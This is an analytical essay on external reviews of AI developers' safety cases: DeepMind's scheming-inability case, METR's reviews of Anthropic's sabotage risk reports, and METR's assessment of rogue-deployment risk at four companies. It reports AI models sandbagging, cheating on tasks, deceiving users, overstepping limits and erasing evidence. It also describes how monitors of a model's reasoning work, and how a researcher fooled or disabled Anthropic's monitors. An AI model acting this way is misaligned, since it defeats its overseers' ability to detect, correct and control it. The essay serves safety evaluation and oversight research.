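In the first counter-case, the reviewers object to the reliance on tests. DeepMind had not ruled out that a model might sandbag, or deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do. The reviewers also argue that when the stakes are high, tests can never provide enough assurance about a system whose inner workings nobody understands. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain in a 2024 paper, if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same number again is only about 50%. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the failure rate expected of airliners, about one in a billion hours, would therefore take around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers need far less testing because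 they have good reasons, based on the design, to expect few or no critical faults, whereas DeepMind offered little besides test results.

That argument is strong against any claim of near-certainty, but the reviewers introduced the airliner figure as a standard themselves, and DeepMind had set no numerical target. A company might reasonably accept weaker assurance for a small internal trial if it said so and explained why.

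The second counter-case concerns oversight. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people can read, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. DeepMind's own results support the concern, since current models swayed people without detection 35–56% of the time in a test of sabotaging decisions. The test measures persuasion as much as stealth, but a company that relies on human judgement as a safeguard should still worry about the result.

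The third counter-case is that even perfect test results would not show that DeepMind controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from interference or gives anyone the authority to stop a deployment. This objection seems right for a deployment decision, though meeting it would require evidence that a research paper would not normally contain.

A counter-case is easier to write than a safety case because one strong defeater is enough for it to succeed, but it needs checking too. The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of their counter-cases but left them out to save space, so readers cannot check each step.

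### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital defeat the premise?

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on an unqualified claim in its diagram: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." The reviewers looked for counter-examples and focused mainly on two corporate accidents.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces a July 2024 outage to February, when the company's engineers introduced a kind of detection rule with 21 input fields. The code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values. Tests missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July, staff released a rule that needed a specific value there. An automated validator passed the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs. Computers that received the rule crashed when they tried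 to read the missing value. According to Barrett and colleagues, the outage affected 8.5 million systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

In 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, incorrectly installed new code in an order-routing system, according to *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013), an announcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The new code triggered a function that had been defective since 2005. In 45 minutes, the system sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, 97 automated emails had referred to the error, but nobody acted on them.

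Knight Capital is the weaker counter-example. Its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The SEC also found that the firm lacked adequate controls for installing and testing code, which makes the accident poor evidence of what can happen under ordinary oversight.

The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample, because its estimated cost was above the threshold and the faulty rule got through several layers of checks. DeepMind's statement is therefore false if taken literally. But the safety case could rely on a narrower claim, that people who *try* to cause severe harm will fail under ordinary oversight unless they are exceptionally stealthy, and CrowdStrike's engineers were not trying to cause harm. When honest people release many updates, one may eventually set off a hidden fault by chance. A saboteur has to find or create such a fault and get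 it released on purpose, which might take rare skill. But a saboteur can also look for gaps in the checks, and a mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs would look like an innocent mistake if anyone found it.

The outage therefore weakens the narrower premise but does not refute it. It shows that one faulty update can get past several checks and do severe damage, so DeepMind needs evidence that its oversight would stop a saboteur. We still don't know how much stealth the saboteur would need. A deliberate act would be a better test. The reviewers briefly mention one at Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets, but they do not analyse it.

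The premise is harder to test because DeepMind does not define "default oversight". Releasing the rule in stages would have limited the damage, but CrowdStrike introduced staged releases only afterwards. DeepMind could reply that its own default oversight includes staged releases, and nothing in the safety case would show whether that is true.

### What the structure added

The reviewers had already raised many of their doubts on first reading, so it is hard to say how much the structured method contributed. The first reading was also an imperfect baseline, because the team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before. The reviewers noticed that members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more problems at the start, so the choice of reviewers may matter as much as the choice of method.

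Structure did not guarantee that the team would follow up every doubt. When the reviewers went back to their first notes, they found four significant points that they had not developed:

- DeepMind examined whether the model could scheme and not whether it was inclined to.
- It treated scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.
- A model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
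- The paper presents an argument about inability but seems to rely on human control.

The first point is a weak objection, since an inability argument, by design, doesn't address whether the model is inclined to scheme. The last point deserved more work, because an argument from control needs evidence that the overseers would catch a scheming model, and DeepMind had very little.

The two people who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise useful for their own understanding but did not find its outputs directly useful. They recommend it only if time permits.

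The structured work probably helped most with details that a quick reading would miss, such as the exact content of the cited papers and the overlap between the situational awareness tests. This is hard to confirm because the review does not include the full notes from the first reading, and no second team spent the same number of hours on the paper without the method. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0 and co-wrote the review, so its favourable account of the method needs an independent test.

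The reviewers spent some of their four person-months on work that a developer would normally do. They had to write their own system model, risk pathways and definition of severe harm. They say that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material. They note that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had more contact with Anthropic when reviewing the company's risk reports.

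### DeepMind's side, and the four-month limit

The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have intended it to meet. If the paper was a research exercise, the missing hazard log and risk targets are not serious failings. DeepMind would still need some other argument to justify using the model internally.

The reviewers also praised the paper as clearly structured, thoughtful in its tests, and more open about its assumptions than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. DeepMind's researchers warned that their human comparison scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". A company that had published only its test scores would have given outsiders much less to criticise. The reviewers worried that their criticism might discourage such openness. They attributed the gaps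 to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

DeepMind listed the doubts about its safety case, called defeaters, and said that the case should hold for the near future. But it did not estimate the risk that the defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, this omission alone left the case unfinished.

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was not tied to anything measurable. Better planning and a better grasp of what people are thinking make a model more useful but also make scheming easier, so DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve the abilities that its safety case said were missing. The reviewers wanted a list of events that would trigger a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test results or wider use.

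Four months is also short compared with the time outside review takes. Counting from publication in May 2025, the four months ended in September, and the review appeared the following April. A team that started on the day of publication and worked at the reviewers' pace would have finished with one month left.

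## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, reviewed by METR

The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked from published documents. They pointed to METR as an evaluation organisation with closer contact with a developer. Between August and October 2025, METR reviewed a similar argument from Anthropic. It received the confidential version and questioned the company, which revised the document in response. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and in 2026 it agreed again about a more capable model, with more reservations. In a further review that May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the company's conclusion.

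### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) called its sabotage risk report a pilot because no rule yet required it. The company had judged that its model Claude Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its own policy would require the kind of argument the report makes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for later obligations. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

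Anthropic defines "sabotage risk" as the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The company examined nine risk pathways. Most involve the model's actions within Anthropic, where it might do deliberately poor safety research, plant flaws in code or training data, leak secrets, copy itself to an outside server or run unsupervised. The last two concern other AI developers and governments that use the model.

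Three general claims cut across the pathways:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
3. It probably has no dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex that misbehaviour would have to be. A model that makes obvious mistakes and cannot hide them will struggle with complex acts, so the first two claims make pathways that need such acts less likely. Pathways that need many separate acts require a model that pursues the same goal every time, which the third claim makes unlikely. One simple act could be enough for a leak. Anthropic named leaks as the pathway it was least able to rule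 out, though also the one furthest from direct catastrophe.

Three claims cover the nine pathways, so a reviewer doesn't have to check nine separate arguments, but an error in one claim weakens the arguments about several pathways at once.

Anthropic wrote the argument so that it could also cover later models. It listed 13 conditions that must continue to hold, each with an example of what would call it into question. One example is a new model trained with a fivefold increase in computing power over the last model covered. Another is a deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing. Under these conditions, the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released before METR finished its review. DeepMind's reviewers had asked for triggers like these instead of a four-month limit.

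### How METR checked it

METR had about ten weeks for the review, from 20 August to publication on 28 October. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received an unredacted draft, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. The team could also ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared chat channel. This external review was separate from METR's later independent assessment of four AI companies.

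Early on, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions. The reviewers expected that their assessment could fail if any of these was false. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that the model did not do unusually large amounts of hidden computation between one visible word and the next. A third was that its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, was not misleadingly innocent.

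The checklist was most useful on that last point. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This correction depended on METR being able to question Anthropic and asking for more detail after the first answer.

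METR tried to verify the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By publication it had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the answers. One interview is very little verification for ten assumptions about a complicated system. METR also could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. The review therefore depends largely on Anthropic having answered honestly and knowing its own systems well.

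### The grades

METR graded 16 claims, including the overall conclusion, the general claims and each pathway. It asked whether the reasoning supported the claim (analytical rigour), whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and fully (adequacy of information), and whether METR agreed. Some of the results were:

| Claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
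| It is unreliable at very complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| The report also covers Opus 4.1 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |

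The grades depend on the severity of individual issues. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but, in METR's judgement, leaves the key conclusion intact. A critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. A claim with only minor issues still gets "sufficient", while "non-critical" means METR found at least one significant issue but no critical ones.

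This scale quickly shows readers where the argument is weak and whether each weakness affects the conclusion. But METR gives no rule for combining issues. Several significant issues that are each harmless to the conclusion alone could be serious together, especially if they share a cause. The reviewers use their overall judgement to decide whether the combination is serious.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The drop shows that Anthropic responded to criticism, but it does not measure exactly how much Anthropic fixed. Some of the remaining issues were new, so METR must have raised more than 23 in all, and Anthropic settled some in conversation or in writing. Readers can judge the improved report better than they can judge the draft that Anthropic first considered ready for review.

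### Can Opus 4 hide its reasoning?

The most instructive disagreement was over the second general claim, that Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had some good evidence for this from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic cautioned that it might not have drawn out the model's full ability.

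The word "complex" is a difficulty because Anthropic did not say where complex tasks begin, though it gave sabotaging an experiment and launching an unauthorised copy of the model as examples. METR suggested that Anthropic define complex tasks by length and state how long a task must be before the model can no longer hide what it is doing.

The vague wording matters because Anthropic used the claim to defend its behavioural tests, which it relied on to show that the model had no dangerous goals. A misaligned model could spoil those tests by recognising them, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaving well. Anthropic considered this very unlikely, partly because the model would have to work out how to conceal its motives without writing down its reasoning. METR replied that recognising a test might be simple. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its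 results, could teach it to do so without any written reasoning, and a claim about complex tasks would not rule that out.

Suppose a reviewer found Opus 4 concealing its motive during a five-minute coding job. Anthropic could answer that the job was not complex. If the reviewer instead watched the model give itself away during a two-day project, that would show nothing about five-minute jobs. Neither result could settle the claim as Anthropic worded it. A claim about every task that takes a skilled person more than an hour would be different. One counter-example would refute it, and readers could see at once that it says nothing about spotting a test in a few seconds. (The durations are invented.)

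METR graded the imprecise wording as a minor issue but two of its consequences as significant: the model might hide bad goals without reasoning about them in writing, and evaluation awareness might have affected the tests more than Anthropic allowed for. The three issues are more closely connected than the grades suggest, since a precise claim would have exposed the gap earlier. METR still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, given its experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so the disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

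### Which evidence would change the conclusion?

METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently or proved wrong. Anthropic had given three reasons for the second claim: the model's similarity to earlier ones, its general unreliability, and the results of targeted tests such as SHADE-Arena. Anthropic wrote that much of its assurance came from the first two. A reader still can't tell from this how far confidence should fall if, for example, the test results were mistaken.

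METR classed this as a minor issue too. It matters more to anyone auditing a 60-page argument, because reviewers with ten weeks cannot check everything and need to know where an error would do the most damage. Anthropic's 13 conditions for covering later models come close to what METR wanted and show that the company could have supplied it. But they mostly describe changes that would make the argument out of date, and they do not rank the evidence about Opus 4 itself.

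Pathways also lacked some of this detail, which was the third significant issue. METR found it unclear how Anthropic had decided that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be complicated for a model. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and without any, current models might conceivably manage it.

### What METR's verdict on the redactions tells a reader

Anthropic removed some text from the public version, either to prevent misuse or to protect commercial secrets, and asked METR to comment on the redactions. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed and how much, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

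METR found the redactions relatively small and thought they struck a reasonable balance. The redactions covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers know that nothing else was removed.

Only the redactions about the differences between models were material to METR's assessment. They included an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4, which helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public note saying that it had shared such an estimate, but did not publish the number. Readers can infer that METR saw the figure and found it consistent with the argument, but they cannot check it themselves, and METR had to trust Anthropic that it was accurate.

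A favourable verdict on redactions also covers only information that was in the unredacted report. In its 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR noted that Anthropic had shared further information in private correspondence, and that METR had not assessed whether each piece should have been made public.

### A report that changed during its review

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold for automating AI research, but such judgements were becoming harder to make with confidence. Anthropic had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). It published its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, and METR's official review began the next day.

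Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 made four general claims instead of three. It claimed that the company's training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, that the model could not have hidden such goals from the tests, and that the model's limits and the company's safeguards would make ambitious harm very difficult. The number of pathways fell to eight because leaks no longer had a separate one.

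In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible". However, it found significant issues with 8 of the 15 claims it graded, up from 5 of 16 in the pilot, and it was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden its goals from the tests.

One of METR's major objections was that Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR had raised a similar concern about Opus 4. It now had more reason to worry because Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though METR had not checked the two models in the same way. If Anthropic's tests had missed behaviour like this, they might also have missed more serious misbehaviour.

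The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had initially said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding or put pressure on them, and an outsider cannot tell which without knowing what Anthropic asked.

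METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is relevant evidence, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A few weeks without a major incident is also weak evidence about rare or slow forms of sabotage. Even 30 years of flying wrongly reassured the Nimrod's operators that the aircraft was safe.

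METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. On 3 March, Anthropic sent back a revised report, so some of METR's criticisms addressed passages that had since changed. METR published a separate review of each version, with a list of the differences, rather than quietly updating its review as it did in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, drops two significant and six minor issues and raises the grade for the first general claim. It keeps both major objections and the overall conclusion.

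METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first review, because it describes the report as METR first received it. This makes sense for judging how well Anthropic assesses risk without help, but readers who want to know the current state of the argument need the second review. When METR published its reviews, Anthropic had not yet updated the public report, so METR could only tell these readers that it expected the new version to resemble the one it had seen.

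In its list of differences, METR quotes the issues it removed, but for most of them it does not say whether Anthropic supplied better evidence, reworded the claim or dropped it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether those issues were removed because the evidence improved or because Anthropic claimed less.

METR dropped or downgraded other issues because of private correspondence with Anthropic, and marked which ones. In one exchange, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems with its SHADE-Arena experiments and said that Opus 4.6's score for concealing a harmful side task was probably too high. These disclosures, which readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have seen, made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

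Anthropic had considerable power over what METR could publish. In 2025, the company reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement and made no changes. In 2026, it had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. The only change that year was that METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only confidential details.

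### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

On 24 February 2026, while METR was still working on its review, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had written these reports with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all its publicly available models, as well as internal models that Anthropic thinks could pose significant additional risks. It must explain the threats, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify that risk.

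The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and says it will openly grade its progress, but they are not firm commitments and it may change them. The roadmap is separate from the risk report, which describes what exists, so a reviewer can refuse to count planned safeguards as evidence that today's models are safe.

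Anthropic adopted METR's headings from the pilot for outside review, including all four questions about redactions. Reviewers must know how tests of AI models can mislead, have reasons to be candid and have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic gives them a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may publish anything except confidential details, and they may complain publicly about how Anthropic treated them.

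METR fits this description fairly well. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free access to their models. An evaluator that needs access still has some reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. For now, a "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic's own officers, board or trustees decide whether a report meets these conditions. In other cases, the company says only that it will "work toward" regular outside review.

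Under this policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and any deployment plans that follow from it. External reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board, so their comments will usually arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. An unfavourable review could embarrass the company or persuade its board, but nothing in version 3.0 obliges Anthropic to stop because of one.

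*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from the newsletter thezvi, concludes that the policy is a plan of action, not a set of commitments, and that it ultimately depends on trust. This describes the safeguards fairly, since Anthropic can change them, but it undervalues the reporting duties. A fixed schedule and a fixed list of contents make it easier for outsiders to notice when something is missing.

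### Later reports

Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy, also from February 2026, covered several kinds of risk. METR (2026) reviewed only the section on automated research, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic planned revisions in response to the review, and METR again published two documents.

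This time METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, even after taking the planned changes into account. The conclusion may still be true, but a developer cannot rely on it as a safety argument without better evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objects that a survey about how people used the model revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

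When the review appeared in May, it no longer covered Anthropic's most capable model, which was also the one most likely to undermine the argument METR had carefully checked. Staff had been using an early version of that model, Claude Mythos Preview, since 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. A forum commenter, joanv, noticed this and asked whether the risk report should have mentioned the model. The policy did not clearly require this. Anthropic has to cover an internal model only after deciding that it could pose significant extra risk, and then has 30 days to publish its analysis.

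Under changes Anthropic made in April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company alongside the board, can request an external review and must approve the reviewers. The company's August 2026 report covers the situation up to 15 July. The trust had not requested a review of it when thezvi (2026) discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In September, outside researchers at MCNAIR reviewed one part of Anthropic's case, its judgement about chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1, and urged the company to commission independent risk assessments.

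In November, METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. The study was separate from METR's reviews of the risk reports and from Anthropic's plan to host embedded assessors. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. This time Anthropic made extensive redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the missing details could have shown competitors how to go faster. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk.

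Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her reading is plausible but not certain, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own assessment of where it stood against the policy. If the company agrees with Cotra, its next heavily redacted risk report on such a model will need a full external review.

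## METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports tested claims that Anthropic had written. In early 2026, METR also built its own argument about the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps with little human help. METR published its argument on 19 May 2026 in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report concerns "rogue deployments", meaning sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

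METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. A report on particular models can miss the one that matters most, as METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report did. For the new assessment, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time. The lesson for lawmakers, according to the advocacy newsletter post *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, is that rules about testing public products before release miss the most significant risks, which arise inside the companies.

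### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence in each category.

| Part | Main evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, and company information on how staff use agents | Agents complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but are much weaker at strategy and stealth |
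| Motive | Real incidents of cheating and deception, and the incentives that training creates | Agents routinely deceive or overstep limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity | Tests of whether models need written reasoning, company information on monitoring, and a trial attack on Anthropic's monitors | Monitoring a model's reasoning is likely to work, but existing monitors vary in quality and can fail |

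Removing any one of the three would prevent a rogue deployment. METR thought that all three were plausibly present for a small rogue deployment, but judged that agents lacked the means for a lasting one. The conclusion about lasting deployments is therefore an inability argument, like DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it weakens as agents improve.

The evidence on means came from both tests and the companies. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research organisation Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. They did best on tasks like these, where progress is easy to check because an agent can run its program, see what fails and try again. Hiding from investigators offers much less feedback, which may be one reason agents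 were worse at it.

METR also took into account "noteworthy absences of evidence", reasoning that if agents could already do something dramatic, somebody would probably have noticed. This is sensible for abilities that leave visible results, but weaker for stealth, because an agent that was very good at hiding would leave nothing to notice.

METR based its assessment of motive on real incidents. Some came from system cards, which are developers' public technical descriptions of their models. Companies reported others privately, and METR saw more in its own tests. The report includes 44 incidents, according to the newsletter post. METR plotted incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its limits and by what it did to avoid detection. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes one case in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an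 instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence.

METR put little weight on benchmarks that score a model's inclination to misbehave, or on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. This fits its earlier criticism of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, which a model might recognise as tests. Real incidents avoid that problem, but the list can include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed and reported. Readers also can't infer much from the 44 incidents about how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

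The argument is least direct where it moves from these incidents to a motive for a rogue deployment. An agent that lies to its user to finish a job does not necessarily want to escape human control. It might still start unauthorised copies of itself if they helped with the job, which is enough to make a small rogue deployment plausible. To keep one going for months, an agent would probably need a goal that outlasts the task, and METR found little evidence of such goals in the incidents.

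METR's argument about opportunity is based on how well the models can reason without writing. METR tested models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. According to METR, information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. An agent planning something difficult therefore has to write its plan where a monitor can read it. In earlier experiments, METR had found such monitors highly effective when a task required reasoning, largely because the model nearly always wrote out its plan for evading them.

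That protection fails if the written reasoning is misleading. METR ran experiments on how misleading it can be, and the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. Their statement does not rule out unintended effects. Training can shape a model's reasoning without anyone intending it, a possibility Anthropic had to concede during METR's 2025 review.

The most direct evidence on safeguards came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the same attacks would be very hard for current models because their planning is visible. This inference is reasonable as long as someone monitors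 the planning and the monitor works.

METR had more direct evidence about Anthropic's safeguards than about the other companies', because a researcher had attacked Anthropic's monitors. At the other companies, METR depended more on what staff told it. An Anthropic employee had proposed this exercise separately from the four-company assessment, and METR hoped to arrange similar ones elsewhere.

The three parts also affect one another. In METR's 2025 experiments, models that could complete longer tasks were better at both evading monitors and acting as monitors. A jump in ability would therefore change the findings on opportunity as well as means, so a reviewer could not update one part alone.

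### What the companies could withhold

The companies gave METR access to the models' raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and METR wrote a public report that left out the rest.

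Four competing companies had to trust METR, a small organisation, with confidential information. METR (2026) describes a system of six confidentiality levels, in which most METR staff cannot see the most sensitive information. Without something like this, a company might fear that details of its models would reach a rival through METR.

The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and made only minor corrections and additions in response. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's reviews of its own risk report that spring.

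A company could still weaken the support for a conclusion by blocking the publication of evidence. For example, if METR found that monitors often miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, the company with the clearest example could refuse to let METR publish it. METR could keep the conclusion, but readers would have less reason to believe it. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. Anthropic had marked every redaction in its pilot report.

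Companies could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before they approved their non-public information for publication. Readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named joined and then left. A company would have most reason to leave after reading an unfavourable private report, so this option could make an industry look safer than it is. It may also have persuaded cautious companies to take part in a process that nobody had tried before.

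METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its work. It gave this as a reason for offering the silent exit and for setting "a relatively high bar" before objecting to a redaction. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Dropping such claims is normal editing, but METR does not report applying the same caution to flattering ones. If it did not, the omissions would bias the report in the companies' favour, though probably not enough to change the main conclusion. METR says it stands by its conclusions.

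METR also tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, which is a greater loss to readers. Describing monitoring systems as "of variable quality" could mean that all four companies have similar strengths and weaknesses, or that one has poor monitoring and three have good monitoring. A regulator, or a company trying to learn whose methods worked, would respond differently in each case.

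A reader commenting on METR's summary concluded that evaluators need their relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation. That was largely true of this pilot, because METR could not stop the companies from leaving. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Choosing the question

METR defined "rogue deployment" itself and asked about that same danger at all four companies. It therefore avoided a difficulty faced by the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, who had to work out what the company meant by "severe harm" before they could judge its argument. METR could also combine evidence that no single developer had, such as private incident reports from several companies.

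Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) defends this kind of investigation in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Outsiders who only verify those claims would therefore leave much of the risk unexamined. She wants them to form their own hypotheses about the risk and find ways to test them, more as scientists do.

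Her argument is persuasive where a developer has said little or left out a danger, but less so where it has made precise commitments, because somebody still needs to check whether the company kept them. A reviewer of Anthropic's pilot report can ask about each of its 13 conditions for covering later models, whereas an assessment of rogue deployments at four companies could reach a sound conclusion without looking at any of those conditions. The assessment also does not examine each company's deployment plan gate by gate.

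Assessors can also leave gaps. METR's conclusion about rogue deployments does not cover the loosened-threshold pathway from the review of DeepMind's safety case, because every agent in that pathway has permission to run. Anthropic's pilot report did consider deliberate sabotage of safety research, so a reader who wants to know about misaligned agents in general needs both kinds of document.

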